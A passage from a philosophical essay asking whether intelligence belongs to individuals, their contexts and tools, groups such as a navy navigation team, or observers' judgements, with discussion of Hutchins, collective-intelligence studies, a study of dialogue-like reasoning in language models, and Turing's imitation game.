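Barack and Jaegle think the thesis, if right, has three implications. One is that intelligence is *context-bound*, meaning that we can't separate it from the setting in which an agent acts. They imagine Fred, a master maker of stone axes in the Middle Palaeolithic, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. Fred outdid his rivals at one of the hardest crafts of his time, but George makes better tools with hardly any effort and would easily beat Fred in a modern intelligence test. A test based on the skills Fred needed would reverse the result. We also can't assume that Fred would have excelled if he had grown up in George's world. His success depended partly on belonging to a family whose members could become apprentices, and on a willingness to obey a master for years.

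Intelligence is also *task-particular*. A maths exam requires different operations with a calculator than without one, and Barack and Jaegle say that changing the context can change the task. Calling an agent intelligent is then shorthand for saying that it does well at certain tasks in a certain setting. Barack and Jaegle also infer that artificial general intelligence in the strict sense is impossible.

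Their last conclusion is that intelligences are *incommensurable*, meaning that no single scale ranks them all. Any overall ranking depends on how someone weights the tasks, as with the maze and the card game. We can still compare agents on a chosen task with a chosen measure, as when we say that Notto is better than Otto at getting to the museum.

Critics may worry that this makes intelligence too specific, since Notto in the morning is in a slightly different context from Notto in the evening. Barack and Jaegle reply by comparing contexts to a straight line fitted to data. The line y = mx + b stays the same as x and y vary, but changing m or b gives a different line. Similarly, some changes in Notto's circumstances would leave him in the same context, while others would put him in a different one. Barack and Jaegle decline to say which changes do which, so their account leaves open where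 one context ends and another begins.

The case against a single scale of intelligence is strong, but it gives little support to the view that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context. An individualist can reject the single scale and still hold that intelligence is a profile of abilities, all of which belong to the agent.

### Lacking an ability and lacking a chance

A pianist in a room without a piano can't play, but most people would say she still has the ability and only lacks the chance to use it. Someone who never learnt the piano couldn't play in that room either. Since their surroundings are the same, the difference between the two must lie in them. So the pianist has at least one relevant disposition by herself, the disposition to play if someone gives her a piano.

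Barack and Jaegle could agree. They say the battery has its own disposition to drive a current, and they could say the pianist has her own disposition and contributes it to the larger one. The individualist can then reply that this contribution is what people have always meant by her ability.

Such a case can be described in many ways, as Shoemaker's example of a door key shows. On McKitrick's view, the power to open the door belongs to the key alone, although the key has it only while the right lock is in place. By analogy, an ability could depend on context and still belong to the student alone. This directly challenges Barack and Jaegle, because one can accept all their evidence about context without counting the context as part of what has the ability. They say they are neutral about how the boundary of the agent relates to the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic properties, so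 they have not ruled this view out.

David Lewis, drawing on Martin, gives another description in *Finkish Dispositions*. Dispositions can come in pairs, with each thing disposed to respond to the other's presence, and the two produce the response jointly. The key is disposed to turn this type of lock, and the lock is disposed to turn for this type of key. They open the door together, but each has its own disposition. Park reaches a similar result by defining a disposition through what an object would do if it interacted with another object under certain conditions. He argues that this definition is simpler than McKitrick's.

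All of these descriptions fit the same facts about keys and locks, so more experiments with keys wouldn't show which is right. For agents, the question may still be empirical. We can measure the voltage of a battery on its own and use it to predict what the battery will do in many different circuits. If agents had a comparable property that let us predict how well they would do in new contexts, we would have good reason to call it their intelligence. If their results depended mainly on how well the agent and the context suited each other, Barack and Jaegle's unit would be more useful.

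### Embedded or extended

Adams and Aizawa aimed their coupling objection at the extended mind. Barack and Jaegle claim only that a whole can have a disposition that its parts lack, not that a calculator or a notebook thinks, so the joke about the pencil does not directly apply to them. But they still have to get from "the agent can't do the task without this" to "this is part of what does the task", and Adams and Aizawa distrust that type of step. Aizawa (2012) argues in *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited* that the simplest arguments of this type remain common even though most people in the debate recognise them as fallacious.

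Clark and Chalmers rely on more than coupling, because their parity principle appeals to what the notebook does as well as to how closely it is connected to Otto. Adams and Aizawa also dispute the comparison between processes inside and outside the head. When a player imagines turning a Tetris shape, something in her head represents the shape. The image on the screen is the shape she has to turn, not a representation of it. They think cognition requires states with a meaning of their own, so for them pressing the button to turn the shape isn't the same process happening outside the head.

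Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains process information differently from electronic devices, and give understanding language, recognising faces and driving cars as examples of things that need a brain. Machines now do all three, so this evidence is much weaker than it was. They could still say that machines do these things by different principles, or that the meaning of a machine's states comes from its makers and users. Clark replies to the argument about different principles that Otto's notebook and Inga's memory may work in the same way at a more general level of description, such as storing, changing and retrieving information. Adams and Aizawa accept this possibility, but say that he hasn't shown any interesting scientific regularity at that level.

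The philosopher Robert Rupert defends a position between the two, that cognition is *embedded* in its surroundings but does not extend into them. Wheeler explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition* that, on the embedded view, thinking often depends on tools, and sometimes can't happen without them, but the thinking stays in the brain. He treats this view as the default because it explains the same performances as the extended view with a less controversial claim. Anyone who claims that thinking literally extends into the world has to show what the embedded view leaves out.

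Clark's best candidate for a thinking system that extends beyond the brain is a loop in which a person writes a sentence, reads it back, and has a new idea because of how it looks on the page. Her own output has become an input that drives her thinking, so the page seems to be more than an outside source of information. Wheeler replies that the loop may improve her thinking without being a thinking system itself, because her brain does the thinking and the other parts only help.

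Some writers argue that when two things influence each other closely enough, they form a single system that we can't divide. Their example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine's speed changes the angle of the arms, which in turn changes the engine's speed. Wheeler points out that we can still tell which quantity belongs to the engine and which to the governor. Even if a person and her notebook form one system in this sense, that doesn't settle which parts of it are cognitive.

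Wheeler himself thinks the extended view can succeed if we find a general account of what makes something cognitive that isn't based on humans alone, so he doesn't settle on the embedded view. For example, people tend to remember the first and last items on a list best. A notebook doesn't share this quirk, but the quirk may be an accident of human memory rather than essential to remembering. He suggests that a suitably organised system for handling symbols, within a complete cognitive architecture, might be enough for some types of cognition. A brain working with written symbols could then be one cognitive system. This avoids the fallacy, but the argument now depends on the suggested account of cognition, which Adams and Aizawa would reject.

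The choice may matter less to engineers. Barack and Jaegle recommend that AI researchers improve contexts as well as algorithms and hardware, and someone can follow this advice and still hold the embedded view. A language model needs a harness to book a flight, whether the ability belongs to the model or to the model and harness together. Wheeler similarly thinks that if nobody can establish the extended view, it will only be a useful source of ideas for researchers who already know how much cognition relies on its surroundings.

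### Generative AI as part of a mind

Clark has since applied his view to programs that produce text and images. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that humans by nature build thinking systems that combine biological and non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we think about the threats and promises ahead. On this view, a student who drafts an essay with a language model is extending their thinking with a tool, as people have done since they began to write things down.

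A language model differs from Otto's notebook in at least one important way, however. Otto wrote the address himself and accepted it as he did. The model composes answers that its user may never have seen, so these answers fail the fourth of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, past endorsement, which they were unsure about. Without that condition, a person who trusted a chatbot completely might already believe whatever it was about to tell her. *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion* explains that Clark and Chalmers introduced the four conditions to stop the mind from spreading too far, and that critics still want an account of what makes something mental.

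Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose *midtended* cognition as a category between creating something intentionally and extending one's mind with a tool. The term is meant to capture the potentially hybrid character of what a person and a generative system do together. Someone might start a sentence in an email and accept the program's suggested ending because it seems close to what she was about to write. What she does falls somewhere between composing the ending and looking up an old thought. Noller (2025) makes a stronger claim, that language models are constitutive parts of extended human sense-making rather than artificial subjects or mere instruments. People's constant use of the models isn't enough to support this claim, because it is about what sense-making consists of.

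The condition of automatic trust has the awkward consequence that the student whose mind extends furthest into a model may be the one who understands her answers least. A student who checks every figure the model gives her treats its output as she would another person's opinion, which counts against the model being part of her mind. A student who copies down whatever it produces comes closer to meeting the condition. Clark and Chalmers can accept this, because the condition concerns how closely someone has tied a resource into her thinking, not whether it was wise to do so.

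## The view that intelligence belongs to groups, tools and culture

Barack and Jaegle begin with an agent and ask what to add to it, whereas supporters of distributed cognition begin with a task and trace the information it needs, whether that is in someone's head, on a sheet of paper or in what one person calls out to another. Their best-known example comes from the anthropologist and psychologist Edwin Hutchins, who in the 1980s recorded the navigation team of a US Navy helicopter carrier, which he called the *Palau*, as it guided the ship through San Diego harbour. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) treats the whole team as a cognitive system. He argues that human thinking is itself a cultural and social process, not just something that culture and society influence.

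### One position fix

If a navigator sees a lighthouse due north and a water tower due east, she can draw a line south from the lighthouse and a line west from the tower on her chart. The ship is where the lines cross. A third landmark provides a check, because its line should pass close to the same point. If one reading is wrong, the three lines usually form a large triangle.

Near the shore, a team of up to ten people did this on the *Palau*, usually every three minutes. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996), a set of reviews of Hutchins's book, describes the cycle, which went roughly like this:

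1. The quartermaster of the watch, who was in charge, chose three landmarks that appeared on the chart.
2. At a signal over the intercom, two sailors on opposite sides of the ship sighted the landmarks through a device called an *alidade* and read each direction off a compass scale.
3. They reported the numbers to a recorder on the bridge, who wrote them in a log and repeated them aloud.
4. The plotter set each number on a *hoey*, a tool like a protractor, and drew the lines on the chart.
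5. From the new position and the ship's heading and speed, the team estimated where the ship would be at the next fix.

Meanwhile, another sailor measured the depth of the water. Hutchins calls this whole process a computation. *Some simple definitions in Distributed Cognition (DCog)* gives his definition of the term as "the propagation of representational state across representational media". The direction of the lighthouse becomes a number on a scale, then spoken words, then ink in a log, and finally a pencil line. The definition covers both the steps that go through a person's head and those that don't.

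In his critical review *Naval Collective Intelligence*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi notes that one person can fix a ship's position alone if there is no great hurry, but that the Navy divides the task near the shore because it wants fixes so often. A ship doing 10 knots covers about 310 metres a minute, so if one navigator ran from side to side between sightings, the ship would move in the meantime and the lines would be drawn from different places. The ability to produce an accurate fix every three minutes therefore belongs to the team, by the same reasoning that the disposition to light a bulb belongs to the battery, wire and socket together.

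Hutchins argues that tools change the task a person has to do, rather than amplifying the person's abilities. A slide rule replaces multiplication with the easier job of lining up two marks and reading a scale, without making anyone better at multiplying. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) give an example from airliners in *Distributed Cognition*. Pilots rarely thought of their speed as a number, and instead looked at whether the needle on a round dial was in the right region. When designers replaced the dial with a moving digital strip, they still displayed the speed but accidentally removed the needle position that pilots used to judge it.

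Hutchins draws evidence from a breakdown on the *Palau*, which lost steam power on its way into harbour and then lost the use of its main compass. The sailors could measure only the angle between the ship's bow and a landmark. To turn that into a true direction, they had to add the heading on the magnetic compass, a correction for the ship's own magnetism, and another for the difference between magnetic and true north. With made-up figures, the sum might be 40 + 100 + 2 + 14 = 156 degrees. Doing each sum from scratch for three landmarks takes nine additions. But the last three numbers are the same for every landmark, so someone who adds them once, to get 116, needs only five additions in all.

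After many muddled attempts, the team settled into a stable way of dividing these sums that used the shortcut. According to Hutchins, nobody had planned this division, and the team was using it before any of its members recognised it. Each person had only adjusted to what the others were doing, much as walkers create a footpath across a field by following the grass that others have flattened.

### Whose chart it is

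In his contribution to the *Review Symposium*, the sociologist Bruno Latour concluded that Hutchins had left nothing for psychology to study inside individual minds, and he replaced Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" with "I think, therefore we are". His reason was that the processes inside a person simply continue those outside.

Hutchins's evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. A sailor at an alidade has a small job, but he still has to recognise the right tower. The Bactra Review's *Cognition in the Wild* makes a similar point against the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that higher mental functions begin as social relations between people. People need considerable mental equipment before they can enter any social relation, so they can't have acquired all of it through social relations. The review adds that Vygotsky's claim confuses "external" with "social". Someone who counts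 on her fingers or marks a trail with pebbles is using the outside world to think without involving anyone else.

Shalizi's more damaging objection is that everything Hutchins saw fits the orthodox view that thinking happens in individual heads. On that view, a team is just another environment for its members, and a sensible organiser will divide up a task to suit what they find easy. Hutchins treats the chart as part of how the team represents the ship's position, but Shalizi considers it an ordinary external representation that the quartermaster looks at. He says we can apparently assign every representation in the book to a single person. A brain is different, since nobody can find a person's idea of a lighthouse in any one of her nerve cells.

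This is a good test, and the chart fails it. The shortcut the team found after the compass failed comes closer to passing, because for a while it existed only in how people's actions fitted together. But it was a way of working and didn't represent anything. Shalizi himself accepts that groups can think in some sense. He credits the economist Friedrich Hayek with pointing out that markets perform a kind of calculation that no individual trader could.

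Hollan and colleagues would reject the test. They hold that a process is cognitive because of how its elements work together, so not every process in a brain is cognitive, and a process that spans several brains can be. Adams and Aizawa would object that, under their definition, the marks on a chart can't be part of a cognitive process because they have meaning only by convention.

The three-minute fix is the team's performance, and it demonstrates an ability that no member has alone, but neither the performance nor the ability shows that the team understands anything. The experienced navigators understand how the whole cycle works, and Hutchins's evidence gives no reason to think the team has a further understanding that none of them has.

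### What the computer was modelled on

If Hutchins is right, researchers made thinking look more private than it is by modeling it on the computer. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing worked out what a machine could compute by considering a person with a pencil and squared paper. The person looks at one symbol at a time, follows a fixed rule, writes or erases a symbol, and moves to another square. At that time, "computer" still meant someone who did calculations for a living.

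Hutchins observes that when a person works through a calculation on paper, the symbols are on the paper. She sees them and changes them by hand, using notation and rules that came from other people. Engineers then built machines that could work through the rules without her. From the 1950s, many researchers took the machine as a model of the mind, with symbols stored and rearranged inside the head. In Hutchins's view, they had modelled a person together with her paper and her culture, removed the person, and then treated the result as a theory of her mind. They therefore had trouble explaining how people see, move and deal with each other, because they had left out the parts of the person that do these things.

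This is a good explanation of why the early programs did well at algebra and badly at recognising a face, but it doesn't show that the theory is false. People learnt about the heart partly by comparing it to a pump, and the comparison would be correct even if nobody had made it. Hutchins would need to claim that the theory is wrong about how heads work, but he says only that he makes no special commitment about the computations inside individuals. Turing's example also counts somewhat against him, because the person in it could calculate alone in a room, even though her notation has a social history.

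### A general factor for groups

A navigation team may be excellent only at navigation, just as Deep Blue could only play chess. If groups can be intelligent in a more general way, groups that do well at one task should tend to do well at unrelated tasks too, as Spearman's schoolchildren did.

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people individual intelligence tests and then put them to work in groups of two to five. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and in the first of the two studies a single factor, which the researchers called *c* for collective intelligence, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores. It also predicted how well the groups later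 did at a harder task, which was playing draughts against a computer in the first study and designing a building in the second.

More surprisingly, c had little to do with how intelligent the members were. Its correlation with their average score was about 0.15, which corresponds to roughly 2 per cent of the variation. It was more closely related to how well members could judge people's feelings from photographs of their eyes and how evenly they shared the talking. Groups with more women also did better, largely because the women scored higher on the photograph test.

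Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta got a very different result in *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017). In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and neither turn-taking nor the number of women made the predicted difference. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data in the same year and argued that the evidence for any general factor was weak. They worried, among other things, that some groups may not have tried hard, which would lower their scores on every task and make the tasks look related.

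The largest analysis so far supports Woolley's side. In 2021 Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, c, and concluded that how members worked together predicted it better than how skilled they were. With a sample this large, c is hard to dismiss as an accident of the first experiments. It is less certain that good teamwork produces c, because researchers observe teamwork while the group is working, and people may share the talking more evenly because things are going well.

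A strong c also has the limits of a strong g, since Thomson's objection applies to groups as much as to people.

A link with individual IQ wouldn't settle whether the intelligence belongs to the group, although both sides treat it as if it would. A relay team's time depends almost entirely on how fast its members run, yet none of them can run a relay alone. Similarly, the group could have its own ability even if Bates and Gupta are right. An individualist can also accept every correlation in Woolley's study and say that it shows which individual abilities are useful in groups, because reading other people's faces is something an individual can do, and the researchers measured it one person at a time.

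### Knowledge that accumulates

Most of the people who helped the student with her compound interest were never in the room with her. Their help reached her through culture, which Hollan and colleagues describe as a process that accumulates partial solutions to common problems, so that nobody has to start from scratch, but that can also blind people to other solutions. Hutchins used the same idea to reject the division of minds into primitive and advanced. Navigators in Micronesia crossed hundreds of miles of open ocean without charts or compasses, by watching where the stars rose and set relative to islands they often couldn't see. Hutchins sees navigation with and without these instruments as two traditions that solved the same problem by different means, whereas a person who thinks that technology comes only from individual minds will see the difference in instruments as a difference in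 intelligence.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) base a general thesis on this in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, arguing that human intelligence is "already a collective property, not an individual one". They argue that every great advance in intelligence created a new social unit of thinking rather than simply improving individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate over periods longer than a lifetime. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept the accounts for a grain store without understanding what the system did for the economy. They say the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

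It is doubtful whether the scribe's system was intelligent at all. It may have distributed grain better than anyone could alone, but it couldn't do anything else, whereas the scribe could also bargain, tell stories and bring up children. On Coelho Mollo's account, which requires intelligent behaviour to be general and flexible, the scribe is far more intelligent than the system.

They also say that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups and not with the difficulty of the habitat, but this example may count against them. They cite the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's hypothesis that life in larger groups favoured larger brains. If that is true, social life improved the individual brain, whose role they want to play down. The hypothesis is also disputed. When Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017, diet predicted brain size better than group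 size did.

Evans and colleagues have a stronger case about how much each person depends on earlier generations, but as with the wine glass, that dependence doesn't settle who has the intelligence.

### Language models as cultural technologies

Language models depend on culture even more plainly than the student does, because they learn from what people have written. In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that we should therefore stop thinking of them mainly as intelligent agents. They group the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. Just as a market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, a model condenses a vast body of text into something people can question. If a student asks it about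 compound interest, the answer draws on explanations by many teachers and textbook writers. On this view, the model is a source of other people's knowledge, like a library, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is cleverer than the student.

The comparison explains how a model can be so well informed about things it has encountered only in text. As an argument that the model has no intelligence of its own, it resembles Block's claim that the intelligence in his machine's replies belonged to its builders. Block could point out that his machine looked up complete replies. Farrell and colleagues can't say the same of a language model, which composes sentences that nobody has written before. The model's knowledge came from other people, but so did most of the student's. Farrell and colleagues therefore need some further difference between her and the model, such as that she also learns by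 acting on the world and finding out what happens.

The computer scientist and philosopher Harry Halpin argues in *Artificial Intelligence versus Collective Intelligence* that AI research took its idea of intelligence from philosophers such as Locke and Kant, who began with a self-sufficient individual, and that it then tried to automate that individual. He prefers another tradition in computing, which tried to increase what groups of people could do together. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, belonged to this tradition, and Halpin counts the World Wide Web among its achievements. Today's language models owe much of their ability to text that millions of people put on the web. This is a strong case for building different machines, and perhaps for asking who should profit from the current ones, but someone could accept it and still think that intelligence belongs to individuals.

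James Evans is an author of both the 2025 article and the 2026 thesis, but the two are hard to reconcile. The article advises against thinking of models as agents with minds. The thesis predicts that intelligence will grow through the interaction of many "socially intelligent minds", most of them not biological, and calls for institutions to govern them. It bases part of this prediction on an experiment to detect a society inside a single model.

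### A debate inside one model

Hollan and colleagues noticed that if the way a group is organised determines how it thinks, we can also describe a single mind as a group, as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky did in *The Society of Mind*.

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to *reasoning models*, language models trained to write out their working before they answer. Developers do this with *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward, such as giving a correct answer. The study compared two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models from the same families on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects.

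Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted four behaviours common in conversation in the working: asking a question and answering it, switching to a different point of view, setting views against each other, and reconciling them. After controlling for the problem and the length of the text, questions with answers were 34.5 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's working than in that of its ordinary counterpart, shifts of viewpoint 21.3 points and reconciliation 19.1. The differences for QwQ-32B were larger, at 45.9, 37.8 and 34.4 points. DeepSeek-R1 also showed more of these behaviours on harder problems.

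Gemini also divided the reasoning into separate voices and gave each one a personality. When DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", Gemini found seven voices, including one that kept suggesting alternatives and another that objected when those alternatives added new ideas. It found only one voice in the ordinary model's attempt.

Kim and colleagues tested Gemini on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. It attributed 82 per cent of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. This shows that Gemini can separate speakers when there are several. But every debate had at least two, so the test doesn't show how many speakers Gemini would identify when one person argues with herself on paper, which is the comparison that matters most here.

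Counting voices can't show that they help, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They took a smaller model that had learnt from DeepSeek-R1's output and broke down its internal activity into 32,768 *features*, or recurring patterns. One feature was active mainly on words such as "Oh!", when a speaker expresses surprise or realisation. The researchers strengthened this feature while the model played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32, because (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. Over 1,024 puzzles, the model's accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. When they pushed the feature in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 23.8 per cent.

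The model got much better at Countdown, but it isn't clear that conversation was the reason. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature also helped, but only by about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one, so most of the improvement seems to depend on this particular feature. Strengthening it also made the model check its results against the target nearly six more times per puzzle on average. Perhaps "Oh!" and "Wait" are useful because they usually come before someone looks again at what they have just done, whether or not anyone else is there.

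In their last experiments, Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown. They rewarded correct answers and correct formatting, but not conversational style. Over 250 training steps, the model's accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58 per cent. By step 120 it was using "we" in its written reasoning, which also came to include more questions and more conflict between viewpoints, but hardly any more reconciliation of them.

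Before this training, they also taught some models to imitate dialogues that reached the right answer, and others to imitate monologues about the same problems.

| Model | Training step | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | about 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | about 18% |

This is the best evidence that the dialogue form is useful, because both groups saw the same problems and correct answers. It mainly shows that dialogue speeds up learning, since the Qwen model that had no head start eventually caught up with the one that had imitated dialogues. The models were also very small, and the main task was simple arithmetic.

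### Several speakers or one author

Evans and colleagues describe these results as the discovery of "a community conversation" inside a model. Kim and colleagues, who include two of the same people, are more careful. They decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion, and they doubt that the distinction is clear even in humans. They mention George Herbert Mead and other theorists who held that people learn to think by internalizing conversations with others.

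In a group, one member can have information that the others lack. On the *Palau*, for example, the sailor on the left side of the ship could see a landmark that the sailor on the right could not. The voices in a reasoning model have no such private information, because the same model produces all of them and each can draw on everything the others have written.

Group members can also make different mistakes. Suppose three people each have a 70 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right 78.4 per cent of the time. If they all learnt from the same faulty textbook and always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70 per cent of the time. Voices from one model are probably more like the readers of the faulty textbook, although Kim and colleagues did not measure this.

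The experiments support the view that reasoning models reason partly by imitating dialogue, and the imitation seems to help. In a similar way, a playwright who writes an argument between two characters may discover a real objection that she hadn't thought of, even though she is the only author. The models' reasoning is also social in its origins, because they learnt what an argument looks like from text by people who were arguing with each other. Evans and colleagues stress that nobody trained the models to hold debates, but the models had already learnt from many debates before anyone rewarded them for correct answers. None of this shows that a model contains more than one thinker.

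### Members and wholes

The biologist Michael Levin claims that all intelligence is collective, even a single animal's, because every animal is made up of cells that solve problems of their own. His laboratory produced tadpoles with eyes, jaws and other parts of the face in the wrong places. As the tadpoles grew into frogs, the parts moved along unusual routes until most of the faces looked roughly normal. No single cell knows what a frog's face should look like, so Levin attributes the ability to correct it to the cells as a group. In his view, a brain is another collective, and a person differs from a group of people only in degree.

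Levin's claim undermines one argument against intelligent groups. If nothing made of parts that can act for themselves could be intelligent, people wouldn't be intelligent either. But the claim doesn't settle which collections qualify. The passengers on a bus are a collection of living things, and nobody thinks they form an additional mind. An individualist can also still say that a brain is the right type of collection and a navigation team isn't. Shalizi's test gives one reason for drawing the line there, since the team's members understand navigation and a brain's cells don't.

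The individualist's general reply is that groups only draw on abilities their members already have. On this view, every sailor could take a bearing before joining the team or learnt to do so on board, and the organisation only arranges these abilities. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles* describes how sailors on the *Palau* moved up through harder and more responsible jobs, so senior sailors could supervise juniors and do their work if necessary. Much of what the team could do therefore depended on knowledge that individual sailors had and could take to another ship.

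The reply is right about where the skills come from, but "only an arrangement" is a large concession, because the battery, wire and socket don't light a bulb until somebody connects them. More importantly, the best argument for the individual view also works for groups. We credited the student with her ability because she was the common factor in her successes in the exam hall and at the bank. On a ship, new sailors gradually replace the whole original team, yet the team can still work out the ship's position. The common factor in those successes is the organisation, with its roles, charts, instruments and training. An individualist can point out that the Navy has to teach each new sailor, so the ability survives only because individuals keep acquiring it. That is true, but the teaching is also something the organisation does, not something any sailor brought to the ship.

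## The view that intelligence depends on who judges it

A student, a student with a calculator and a navigation team are all candidates for having intelligence because they all perform tasks. Alan Turing suggested that the observer matters too. In "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. He added that if we can explain and predict what it does, we feel little temptation to see intelligence in it.

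The report then described a small experiment in which a judge plays chess against a person and against a "paper machine", a second person who follows written rules as a computer would. Turing said he had tried a version of this, and that the judge may find it hard to tell the two opponents apart. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) extended the idea to conversation. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead. A computer then takes the man's role and pretends to be human. The computer does well if interrogators mistake it for the human at least as often as they mistook the man for the woman.

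### The average interrogator

Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, argues that Turing's imitation game tests the interrogator's reaction to the machine. On her reading, Turing thought that how we respond to a thing is part of what we mean by calling it intelligent, or in modern terms, that intelligence is response-dependent. The usual reading is that the game tests behaviour, so that a machine thinks if it talks like something that thinks. Proudfoot objects that this doesn't explain the game's design, because someone who only wanted to test a machine's behaviour could set it some problems, without a second contestant or any deception.

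Colour is the standard comparison. On a response-dependent account, a tomato is red if it looks red to people with normal sight in normal light. People can still be wrong about colour, for instance when a white wall looks red under a red lamp. Proudfoot's version for machines also specifies the observers and the conditions. A computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game that allows any topic. "Average" means that the interrogator is not an expert on machines, and "in the actual world" rules out imaginary devices such as Block's stored table. Passing is enough for intelligence but not necessary, since Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail.

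A machine therefore isn't intelligent just because it fools one gullible interrogator, and someone who dismisses it because of how it looks is judging under the wrong conditions. Public opinion doesn't decide the matter either. Turing called it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think, although the philosopher Shlomo Danziger reads him as saying that a machine is intelligent if society comes to see it that way.

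Even on Proudfoot's reading, intelligence still belongs to the machine, just as visibility belongs to a hill, although the hill is visible only to creatures that can see. Response-dependence changes what it is to be intelligent without necessarily changing who or what is intelligent.

### Fooled observers and changing opinions

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published a program called ELIZA, whose best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. It picked out key words and turned people's statements into questions. Someone who typed "I am unhappy" might be asked how long they had been unhappy. Some users confided in it and thought it understood them, which alarmed Weizenbaum. If their judgement were enough to make this true, ELIZA would have understood them just by following a short list of rules.

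*AI and World Models* (2026) similarly argues that people instinctively infer a mind in anything that can hold a conversation, but that a language model contains no beliefs or intelligence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more cautiously that there is no strong evidence that these systems have the states of mind people sometimes attribute to them.

Proudfoot can answer the objection about ELIZA, because its users weren't comparing it with a person. In Turing's game the interrogator questions a human and a machine without knowing which is which, so a habit of seeing minds everywhere should help both contestants equally. Interrogators in the early Loebner contests, which were public versions of the test, were also very suspicious. They would rather mistake a human for a machine than be embarrassed by the opposite mistake, so they would have identified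 ELIZA as a machine quickly.

A harder worry to answer is that a machine could lose its intelligence without changing. Turing saw that people who learn how a machine does something often say they wouldn't call it thinking. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said one might be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand. After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter remarked that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. If such reactions decide whether a machine is intelligent, a program could stop being intelligent when somebody publishes an explanation of how it works.

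A defender of this view can tie intelligence to the judgements of observers as they are now. Similarly, if "red" means looking red to people with the sight we actually have, tomatoes would still be red if everyone became colour-blind tomorrow. But human colour vision is fairly stable, whereas people's experience of machines changes within a few years. An average interrogator in 1950 had never used a chatbot, while one today may use them daily and know what to ask. The two could disagree about the same machine, and the defender needs a reason to prefer one judgement over the other.

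Defenders of this view could avoid that choice by appealing to ideal observers, who are never fooled, but this would make the account empty. The philosopher Crispin Wright warned against defining observers by "whatever it takes" to get the right answer. If ideal observers are simply the people who judge intelligence correctly, we still need to know what they are judging.

### Red and water

Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, agrees that Turing's view was response-dependent but thinks water is a better comparison than red. On the colour model, being red is just looking red to the right people in the right light. People first identified water by how it looked, felt and tasted, but they took these as signs of some underlying nature, which turned out to be H2O. A liquid that seemed like water but had a different nature wouldn't be water. Wheeler suggests that an interrogator's reaction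 picks out intelligence in the same provisional way. The underlying nature would be a way of processing information, which a brain and a computer could share.

Wheeler's version explains mistakes better. Suppose an AI expert refuses to call a machine intelligent because she knows how it works. On the colour model, her verdict is wrong only because people who know less than she does disagree with it, whereas on the water model it is wrong if the machine processes information in the right way. We can also withdraw a favourable verdict after learning how a machine works, as most people would with ELIZA.

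Wheeler adds that the colour model may be circular, though he does not present this as a refutation. We can explain being red by the sensations that red things produce, which are not themselves red. But judging that something is intelligent already takes intelligence, so an account of intelligence based on such judgements may explain very little.

His version has a problem too: nobody has found the equivalent of H2O for intelligence. If somebody did, observers would have helped to find it, but the machine would be intelligent because of its own processing. Proudfoot denies that Turing thought any computation inside a machine could be enough by itself for intelligence. Wheeler's account is easier to defend largely because it makes intelligence depend on a property of the system again, and someone who holds the individual view could accept most of it.

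### Prediction and real patterns

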